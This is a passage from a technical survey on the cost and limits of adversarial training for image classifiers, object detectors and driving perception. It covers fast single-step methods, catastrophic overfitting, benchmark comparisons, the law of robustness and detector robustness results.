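The backward pass for the weights already runs through every layer, so continuing it to the pixels takes almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use this in a method they call "free" training. The program adds the current perturbation to a batch and computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass. It then updates the weights, moves every value of the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the budget. Because this gives only one attack step, the program repeats the same batch $m$ times and carries the last perturbation over to the next batch. To keep the total number of updates the same, it makes $1/m$ as many passes through the dataset. The example model would still take about 100 GPU-hours.

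On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training of a wide residual network with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes and reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 87.25% and 45.84%. On ImageNet at 2/255, free training of a ResNet-50 with $m = 4$ took about two days on four GPUs and reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under PGD.

Free training did less well on ImageNet at 4/255. Two-step PGD training beat it on both clean accuracy (64.1% against 60.2%) and accuracy under PGD (36.3% against 31.8%), but took about three and a half times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap by switching to a ResNet-152, but this took 2.4 times as long to train, and a larger network also needs more computation per frame in a car.

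*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that plain FGSM training, which researchers had largely given up on, could work with a small change. The method draws a random perturbation within the budget, takes one FGSM step of size α from there, and clips the result to the budget. For the toy pedestrian detector with ε = 8 and α = 10, a random start of (3, −5, 6) becomes (−7, 5, −4). This lowers the score to −0.03, compared with −0.28 for FGSM without the random start. In this linear model the random start only weakens the attack, and that matters for explaining why the method works.

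On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network trained using FGSM without a random start had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With a random start and a step of 10/255, accuracy was 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same training tricks reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM. Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training with a random start as just as effective as PGD training, although its accuracy was 4.63 percentage points lower in their own results.

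The best-known figure from "Fast is better than free" is that a network can reach 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, where the original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that saving came from a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, rather than from the single-step attack. With those changes, seven-step PGD also reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step cut the time by a factor of less than three. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, single-step training with a random start matched the 43% robust accuracy of free training in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 60.9%, about three and a half points lower.

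### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also named the failure that had ruined earlier attempts, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this problem from ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

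FGSM takes a single step, which can miss the worst perturbation. A network can therefore lower its loss on FGSM images without becoming robust, if its loss curves so sharply that the step lands on a harmless image. The network is then in effect training on clean images.

Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help because they expose the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting every perturbation in ten-step PGD training to plus or minus ε at each pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so variety made no difference. They argue that a random start mainly makes the perturbation smaller, as it did for the toy detector, and that the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. With a random start, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255. Plain FGSM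 with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random start when they stopped both runs early (45.35% against 45.60%). The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

Catastrophic overfitting barely shows in the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness.

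A weak test can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% after the collapse, even though ten steps broke the network. Engineers therefore need to run at least ten-step PGD on held-out images throughout training, and even testing once per epoch does not reliably warn them in advance. Pan did find a warning sign in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, when the cosine similarity between the directions chosen by the training attack and by PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

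### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training when PGD accuracy drops and keep the last good weights. In Wong and colleagues' experiments this rescued plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.86%, well below what a stable run achieves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead proposed GradAlign, a regulariser that keeps the loss close to linear. It raises the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

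where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere and near 0 if it changes completely from place to place. GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger budgets as well, but training has to differentiate through gradients, which is slow for the same reason as the curvature penalty.

Later remedies try to avoid that computation, and *SORA* (2026) groups many of them into those that add randomness, those that regularise and those that adapt the step size. N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), treats random noise as data augmentation. It draws the noise from a range that can be wider than the budget, then adds the FGSM step without clipping. Shortly before the collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few images, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises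 these abnormal examples with negligible extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a network trained with plain weight decay, an ℓ2 penalty, still lost its robustness late in training.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same small residual networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three random seeds per method. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images. Times are in seconds and accuracies in percent.

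| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 | 17.04 | 28,575 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 19.77 | 28,573 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 | 13.51 | 8,293 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 16.33 | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 18.79 | 8,163 |
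| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 17.87 | 35,944 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 10.20 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 19.88 | 11,463 |

Free and random-start training are now mainly of historical interest because N-FGSM produces more robust models than either in about the same training time. LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. It comes within half a point of the best PGD result on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet, in about 40% of PGD's training time. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

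Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, which is true of the first row. The second row is the fair comparison, because the single-step methods all used averaged weights, and there they are roughly level with PGD training at best. If plain FGSM training, at 1,996 seconds, takes twice as long as standard training, then LIET takes about 2.6 times as long as standard training, or 260 GPU-hours for the example model.

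Memory can also be a problem. One method that starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, about four times as much as plain FGSM training. A perturbation is as large as its image, so a method that stores one for every training image would need far more memory for full-size camera frames.

Pan's more recent method repairs a collapse after it happens. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below the best so far, the method replaces the current weights with their running average. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the repair, none of the four ended in collapse, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in about half the time of PGD training. The repair has to come quickly. In one run, raising the threshold from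 8 to 10 points delayed it by one epoch. By then the averaged weights were also damaged, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

### Fine-tuning a trained model

Engineers who already have a good model can run adversarial training for only a small fraction of the original schedule. If a tenth of the updates is enough for the example model, three-step PGD adds 40 GPU-hours to the 100 already used, and ten-step PGD adds 110. Fine-tuning therefore makes strong multi-step attacks practical, and these also reduce the risk of catastrophic overfitting, which occurs mostly in single-step training.

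*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes an adversarial training run on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model with about 20 billion parameters. The method trains the model to keep its image embeddings, the vectors that represent a picture inside the network, stable under attack. The researchers used two PGD steps per update and 9,000 updates of 24 images each, or 216,000 images, on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. They gave the loss on clean images a weight of 0.5 to keep the model from getting worse at its ordinary tasks.

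The minimum length of an adversarial training run has to be found by experiment for each model. The Swin-B also had standard training before its adversarial training, which at least shows that a model does not have to be trained for robustness from the first update.

### TRADES, AWP and clean accuracy

Two other well-known methods, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), aim at better results rather than cheaper training. TRADES separates accuracy from stability:

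$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's prediction from its prediction on the clean image, so it is a consistency loss that uses an attack instead of a random alteration. Raising β puts more weight on stability and usually lowers clean accuracy. The weight update processes both clean and perturbed images, which adds about one forward-backward round to PGD training.

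AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The perturbation $v$ can change each layer's weights only by a small fraction of their size. Zheng and colleagues' method does something similar with clean images. If the loss on attacked training images stays low when the weights shift, it tends to carry over better to new attacked images. Finding $v$ in one step takes another round, so ten-step training of the example model would take about 1,200 GPU-hours with either TRADES or AWP.

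Neither removes the loss of clean accuracy. Lechner, Amini and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) that the best network trained with TRADES reached 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where standard training easily exceeds 96%. In Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at 2/255, clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.4%. The tradeoff also appears among robust methods. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-100, the method with the highest clean accuracy scored 66.79% clean and 18.83% under AutoAttack, while LIET scored 50.47% and 26.64%.

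Part of the explanation may be that robust networks need to be much larger. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ training examples, but needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input values. That is about 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and more than 150 billion for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts allow, so the true requirement is probably lower, but it should still grow with the size and variety of the images.

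Newer methods recover only some of the lost accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate learners on clean and attacked images and combines their weights. This raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly improved its robustness. The researchers used three PGD steps instead of ten to save computation.

### Is the saving real?

A training method that needs little compute can look more robust than it is if the test attack is too weak. On CIFAR-10, LIET scores 55.97% under 50-step PGD and PGD training with averaged weights scores 54.17%, but under AutoAttack PGD training scores higher. The average for ELLE, another single-step method in the benchmark, falls from 47.19% under 50-step PGD to 32.46% under AutoAttack.

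ELLE's AutoAttack score also has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three seeds, so its average is a poor guide to any single run. A few good runs do not rule out collapse. Pan calculates that four successes out of four are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, because that rate would still produce four good runs in a row about 5% of the time. In another of Pan's runs, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images collapsed, so the final model needs its own test even if monitoring showed no problem.

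Claimed speed-ups should be checked against measured training times and the baseline used. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only selected images in each batch and claims nearly a twofold reduction in training time on CIFAR-10, but it reports 255.62 minutes for full PGD training and 198.53 minutes for the selective version, a reduction of 22%. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports comparable results with 30% of the original computation for adversarial training. If the original is ten-step PGD, that is still about three times the computation of standard training, and more than N-FGSM needs.

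Finally, finding settings that work also takes compute. NuAT, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images across a whole batch, was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's comparison but the least robust on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan's method uses a similar penalty. With the penalty weight that suited CIFAR-10, it reached 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. After trying several values, Pan got 27.15% with less than a third of that weight. For the example model, testing five settings of a single-step method with three seeds each would take 3,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times as much as one run of ten-step PGD.

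## On which networks were these methods tested, and why might the results not carry over?

In 2021, Houben and colleagues, many of whom worked for carmakers and their suppliers, reviewed methods that change the training loss to make a network more robust. They found that researchers had evaluated these methods mostly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and SVHN (small photographs of house numbers), and only sometimes on ImageNet. Researchers had rigorously tested very few of the methods on object detection or segmentation. Papers also used different attacks and settings, which made the methods hard to compare.

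Some of the methods performed poorly even on small images. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard ranked published CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. A method highlighted by Houben and colleagues that pushes the internal features of different classes apart scored 0.28%. A curvature penalty scored 38.50%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training.

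### Test sets since 2021

*RobustBench* also includes a list of models that anyone can download. In May 2026 it had 206 entries, of which 114 were for CIFAR-10, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 42 for ImageNet, and the newest dated from 2024. About four in five entries are therefore for images 32 pixels on a side. The list covers only classifiers, so it includes no detectors, segmentation networks or driving models, and it can't show how often people test detectors elsewhere. The papers on autonomous systems that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed suggest that the gap has narrowed since Houben and colleagues wrote.

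Robust classifiers have improved a great deal. On ImageNet at 4/255, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 2020 is listed with 26.24% robust accuracy and 55.62% clean accuracy, while the top entry on the list, a large Swin transformer, has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. But these models still classify fairly small images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) relies mainly on four robust ImageNet models, all trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A camera image of 1600 by 900 pixels has 29 times as many values. Some methods do run on much larger networks, such as the 20-billion-parameter vision-language model and the Lipschitz networks of up to two billion parameters, but neither result measures driving performance.

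Gains sometimes carry over from tiny images to larger ones. On the list, AugMix has 88.82% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.46% for a larger network with standard training. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raises a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.48% to 49.33%, and accuracy on clean images also rises slightly.

Adversarial training has a more mixed record on corrupted images. Croce and colleagues note that it helps on average on CIFAR-10, but in their example with severe artificial fog, a network with standard training classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. On corrupted ImageNet images, an adversarially trained wide ResNet-50 scores 36.09%, less than an ordinary ResNet-50 with standard training. Hardening a car's camera network against attacks could therefore make it much worse at handling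 fog.

Training settings may not carry over either. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the usual transformer recipe worked poorly for adversarial training of XCiT, a type of vision transformer. Weaker data augmentation, heavier weight decay and a limit on perturbation size that grew gradually during training together raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 12.42 percentage points, to 41.78%. The weaker augmentation helped most. Yet three of the four models in the 2026 study, two of them transformers, used stronger augmentation than the fourth, a ResNet-101. An engineer who moves adversarial training to a new backbone will therefore probably have to search for settings again.

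### Twelve architectures and a second of video

In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether methods that need little compute carry over between architectures, without using adversarial attacks. They took 56,209 frames from YouTube videos, each showing an object from one of 23 classes, and trained 12 convolutional architectures to classify them. For each test frame, they took the five frames before and the five after, at 15 frames per second. Their measure, natural robustness, is the share of these neighbouring frames that a network classifies correctly when it has classified the test frame correctly.

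They then tried six training techniques with 25 hyperparameter settings each. Weight decay and label smoothing were two of them. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a network's scores for a clean image and an attacked copy, clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of clean images, and clean logit squeezing penalises large scores. The sixth technique replaced the usual output function with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. No technique improved natural robustness on every architecture. The paper gives these gains for individual networks:

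| Technique | Network | Gain in natural robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | MobileNet-V1 | 0.8% |
| Weight decay | ResNet-V1-152 | 1.2% |
| Clean logit pairing | VGG19 | 1% |
| Clean logit squeezing | VGG19 | 1.3% |

These gains are small, and some of the improvement could be luck from choosing the best of 25 settings. More accurate networks generally had higher natural robustness, and pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy from 72.5–80.4% to 83.9–88.7%. On this evidence, an engineer who wants steadier predictions from frame to frame would do better to pick a more accurate pretrained network than to add a regulariser to a less accurate one.

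Gu and colleagues also measured how much pixel values change between neighbouring frames. In frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213 out of 255. In only 1.6% of pairs was the largest change 16 or less, the upper limit they considered typical for adversarial examples. The frames can still look almost identical, because a sharp edge that moves by one pixel changes just a few values from dark to bright. When a network was right on one frame and wrong on its neighbour, the difference between the frames exceeded the adversarial limit in 99.9% of cases. A car at 20 metres per second moves 1.3 metres between such frames, so its cameras constantly produce changes of this kind, which adversarial training at 8/255 never includes.

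Natural robustness correlated much more strongly with robustness to some simple image changes than to others. Across 24 trained models, the correlation was 0.97 for small shifts of the image, 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, 0.65 for Gaussian noise, and slightly negative for pixelation. A team without suitable video could therefore test on shifts and colour changes instead, but good results on noisy images would be much weaker evidence of natural robustness.

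### What 8/255 means on a camera image

A budget of 8/255 per value limits each pixel in the same way whatever the size of the image. The Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the whole perturbation does depend on size. If every one of $d$ values changes by ε, the length is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The last column of this table shows how many pixels could instead go all the way from black to white for the same length.

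| Image | Values | ℓ2 length at 8/255 | Pixels from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 49 |
| Camera, 1600 × 900 | 4,320,000 | 65.2 | 1,417 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 1.7 can completely alter at most one pixel. On the camera image, a change of length about 65 can completely alter 1,417 pixels, a square of about 38 by 38 that could contain a distant pedestrian or a traffic light. A network whose output stayed the same under every such change would have to give the same answer whether the light was red or green, which would make it useless for driving. An ℓ2 guarantee wide enough to include all changes of 8/255 is therefore not a sensible goal at this resolution, although it may be on CIFAR-10.

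The opposite mistake is to keep the ℓ2 budget from the small images. CIFAR-10 researchers often use a budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the camera image, that changes each value by about a sixteenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than the rounding error of an ordinary image file. Image size also affects certificates based on a Lipschitz constant. By the formula that Massena and colleagues use, a network with $K = 1$ needs a margin of 2.5 to guarantee that no 8/255 perturbation changes its prediction for a CIFAR-10 image, and a margin of 92 for the camera image.

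This does not prove that networks with large inputs are more fragile, because the distance between two different scenes also grows with $\sqrt{d}$. If we enlarge pictures by repeating each pixel, the distances between them and the length of the perturbation grow by the same factor. A network that first averages the repeated pixels is then exactly as robust as before. The difficulty comes from the extra detail in high-resolution images. A pedestrian who fills 20 by 60 pixels occupies 3,600 values, about as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker can also change the 4.3 million values around the pedestrian. How much that helps the attacker depends on how much the detector relies on the surroundings, which a CIFAR-10 test does not measure.

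### Several outputs, over time

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, exclude image classification from their analysis because a car needs what they call dense predictions, such as a class for every pixel or a box for every object. The training loss for these predictions is a sum over many outputs, so an attack that targets the total loss may leave some outputs unchanged.

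Suppose the toy pedestrian detector also estimates the pedestrian's distance. The gradient with respect to the three pixels is (−0.018, 0.014, −0.007) for the classification loss and (0.030, 0.010, −0.020) for the distance loss. The sum is (0.012, 0.024, −0.027), so FGSM on the total loss changes the pixels in the directions (+, +, −). With a budget of 8 per pixel, this damages the distance estimate as much as possible. But to first order it raises the classification loss by only 0.024, compared with 0.312 for an attack on classification alone, and the detector still reports the pedestrian. Adversarial training on the total loss would therefore protect this network's distance estimate but hardly protect its classification. Changing the weights of the two losses only changes which task is poorly protected, and attacking each task separately multiplies the number of attack steps.

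A regression output, such as a distance or a steering angle, also has no natural threshold for being wrong. Almost any perturbation changes it a little, so someone has to decide how large an error must be to matter. The loss may also be a poor measure of how serious an error is. Abrecht and colleagues give the example that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, a difference that the standard classification loss does not account for. An attack that maximises this loss therefore may not produce the most dangerous error for the car.

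Driving systems also have to track objects across video frames. Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that find an object in some frames of a short video and lose it in others, which makes tracking harder. Standard adversarial training treats every image separately and puts no limit on this flicker. A tracker can bridge a short gap, and long gaps are rare if misses are independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently each time, it will miss five frames in a row about once in 100,000 frames, or roughly once in two hours of footage at 15 frames per second. But fog or a dirty lens affects every frame in much the same way, so the misses come in runs. Average accuracy on single images cannot distinguish independent misses from runs of misses.

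### The law of robustness

A network may also simply be too small to be robust on large and varied data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the result behind the estimate that a smooth fit to $n$ training examples of $d$ values each takes about $nd$ parameters. Take a model $f$ with $p$ parameters of reasonable size. If the model fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors,

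$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and $\tau$ is how far the squared training error lies below $\sigma^2$. With $p = n$, the slope must be of order $\sqrt{d}$ somewhere. The slope can stay constant as the data grow only if $p$ is at least of order $nd$.

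The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data. Suppose the labels are random, half of them 1 and half −1. A nearly constant function is unlikely to match them, and the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

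The bound cannot be much improved, because a simple model nearly meets it. The model stores every training image with its label and places a smooth bump around each one, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

If a driving dataset has one million camera frames of 1600 by 900 pixels, the product $nd$ is 4.3 trillion, over 200 times the vision-language model's 20 billion parameters.

The true requirement may be far smaller, because what should count is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images really vary. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, but they doubt that these figures fit their setting, since the scale of the variation matters too. The requirement depends heavily on which value one chooses:

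| Dimension used for $d$ | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | One million camera frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 154 million | 4.3 trillion |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 1 billion |
| 40 | 2 million | 40 million |

The results for the camera frames range over five orders of magnitude, so an engineer cannot use the law to determine whether a driving model with a few billion parameters is large enough.

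Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In Mądry and colleagues' work on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at three million. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that one to ten million parameters are needed, which is closer to these results than the 60,000 given by the old rule of one parameter per example. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and one billion.

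The law gives a network size that is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) mentions one family of models that stays fragile at every size. The factor $d$ also depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of only $\sqrt{n/p}$, which a model with one million parameters could satisfy on our million frames. The law also does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

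Two features of driving might seem to put it outside the law, but neither clearly does. The first is that a planner outputs many numbers instead of one. Peter shows that the bound survives for $K$ outputs, with a loss of at most a factor $\sqrt{K}$. In one respect a planner suits the theory better than a classifier, since Bubeck and Sellke measure error by squared distance. (Later work has extended the law to common classification losses, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes.)

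The second feature is that consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a million of them contain much less information than a million independent frames would. Peter proves that the same bound holds when each sample depends on the one before. However, his theorem requires over 2,700 times as many samples as parameters, and even more when the samples are strongly correlated. A million frames would therefore cover only models with fewer than 370 parameters, so the effect of correlated frames on real driving networks is still unknown.

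### Larger models and more data

Larger networks and more data ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on classifiers, as we would expect if robust networks lack size and data. Within each half of this table, the training recipe stays the same and only the network size increases. The figures are from Croce and colleagues' list.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
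| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| | WRN-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-T | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| | ConvNeXt-S | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| | ConvNeXt-B | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% | 57.70% |

More training data can help even more. With one training recipe from 2020, a WRN-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. Adding extra images raised these to 91.10% and 65.87%. The best CIFAR-10 model on the list has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, about one percentage point below the clean accuracy of the list's network with standard training. The loss of clean accuracy that made early adversarial training unattractive has almost disappeared on this dataset.

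That model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used 238 training runs to work out how robustness depends on model size, dataset size and the quality of generated images. The researchers matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing better settings, because the earlier model had been too large for its training budget. A bigger network is therefore not always the best use of extra computing. They conclude that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, not just scale.

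In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) similarly found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. They also found some of the best published techniques hard to reproduce exactly. This suggests that even small changes in the training set-up, far smaller than those involved in moving to a driving network, can undo the techniques' gains.

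Extra data also have limits. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and found that each doubling of the dataset helped less than the last, and that more data eventually stopped helping unless the network also grew. It also describes a set of one million generated CIFAR-10-style images whose makers filtered them with a model trained on 940 million pictures. Driving teams can record plenty of ordinary road, but they have the fewest examples of the rare situations where robustness matters most, and a generator trained on the same recordings may not supply more.

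Computation is probably the harder limit. The 238 runs used more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations on images of 32 by 32 pixels. A camera image has about 1,400 times as many values, and the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion, so the same study at camera resolution would take over $10^{25}$ operations. A team could train a large robust network in a data centre and then distil it, which means training a small network, fast enough for the car, to imitate it. Bubeck and Sellke show that their law still applies to the small network, because the bound depends on that network's own parameter count and loosens by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

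## Do the methods work on object detection, segmentation and 3D perception?

Adversarial training makes object detectors and segmentation networks more robust, and it works much better when the backbone was first adversarially trained as an image classifier. But most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs rather than road scenes, and several early gains in robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. Researchers have mostly measured how vulnerable the 3D detectors used in driving systems are to attack, and have seldom made them more robust.

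### From one label to many boxes

A detector's backbone turns the image into a grid of features, and its head turns these into boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. For an image with $K$ objects, the training loss adds up two errors per object:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L_{\text{cls}}(k) + L_{\text{box}}(k)\big]$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is large when the class is wrong and $L_{\text{box}}$ when the box is in the wrong place. An attack can use either loss or their sum as its objective.

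Tests score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 60 tall, and an attack shifts the predicted box 7 pixels to one side. The boxes share 780 pixels and together cover 1,620, so the IoU is 0.48 and the pedestrian counts as missed. The same shift on a car 200 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.93.

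Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance across confidence thresholds. A lower threshold lets the detector find more of the real objects, but it also produces more false boxes. AP is the share of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over the range from finding few objects to finding all of them, and then over classes. AP50 is AP computed with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### Why earlier gains were overstated

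*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) re-tested three methods for training robust detectors. MTD attacks whichever of the detector's two losses is larger for each object. CWAT gives rare classes more weight in the attack. AARD adds a small network that classifies each image as clean or perturbed, and the detector adapts its weights accordingly.

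The original evaluations had used FGSM, or PGD with steps as large as the whole budget, ε. With steps that large, a PGD attack that starts from the clean image can only change each pixel value by −ε, 0 or ε. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/4, and ran separate attacks on the classes and on the boxes. The table gives AP50 at a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object. SSD is an early detector that takes images of 300 by 300 pixels, and Faster R-CNN is a more modern one that ran at 1000 by 600.

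| Detector and training | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| SSD, AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| SSD, MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| SSD, CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| SSD, plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| SSD, plain, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
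| Faster R-CNN, plain, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

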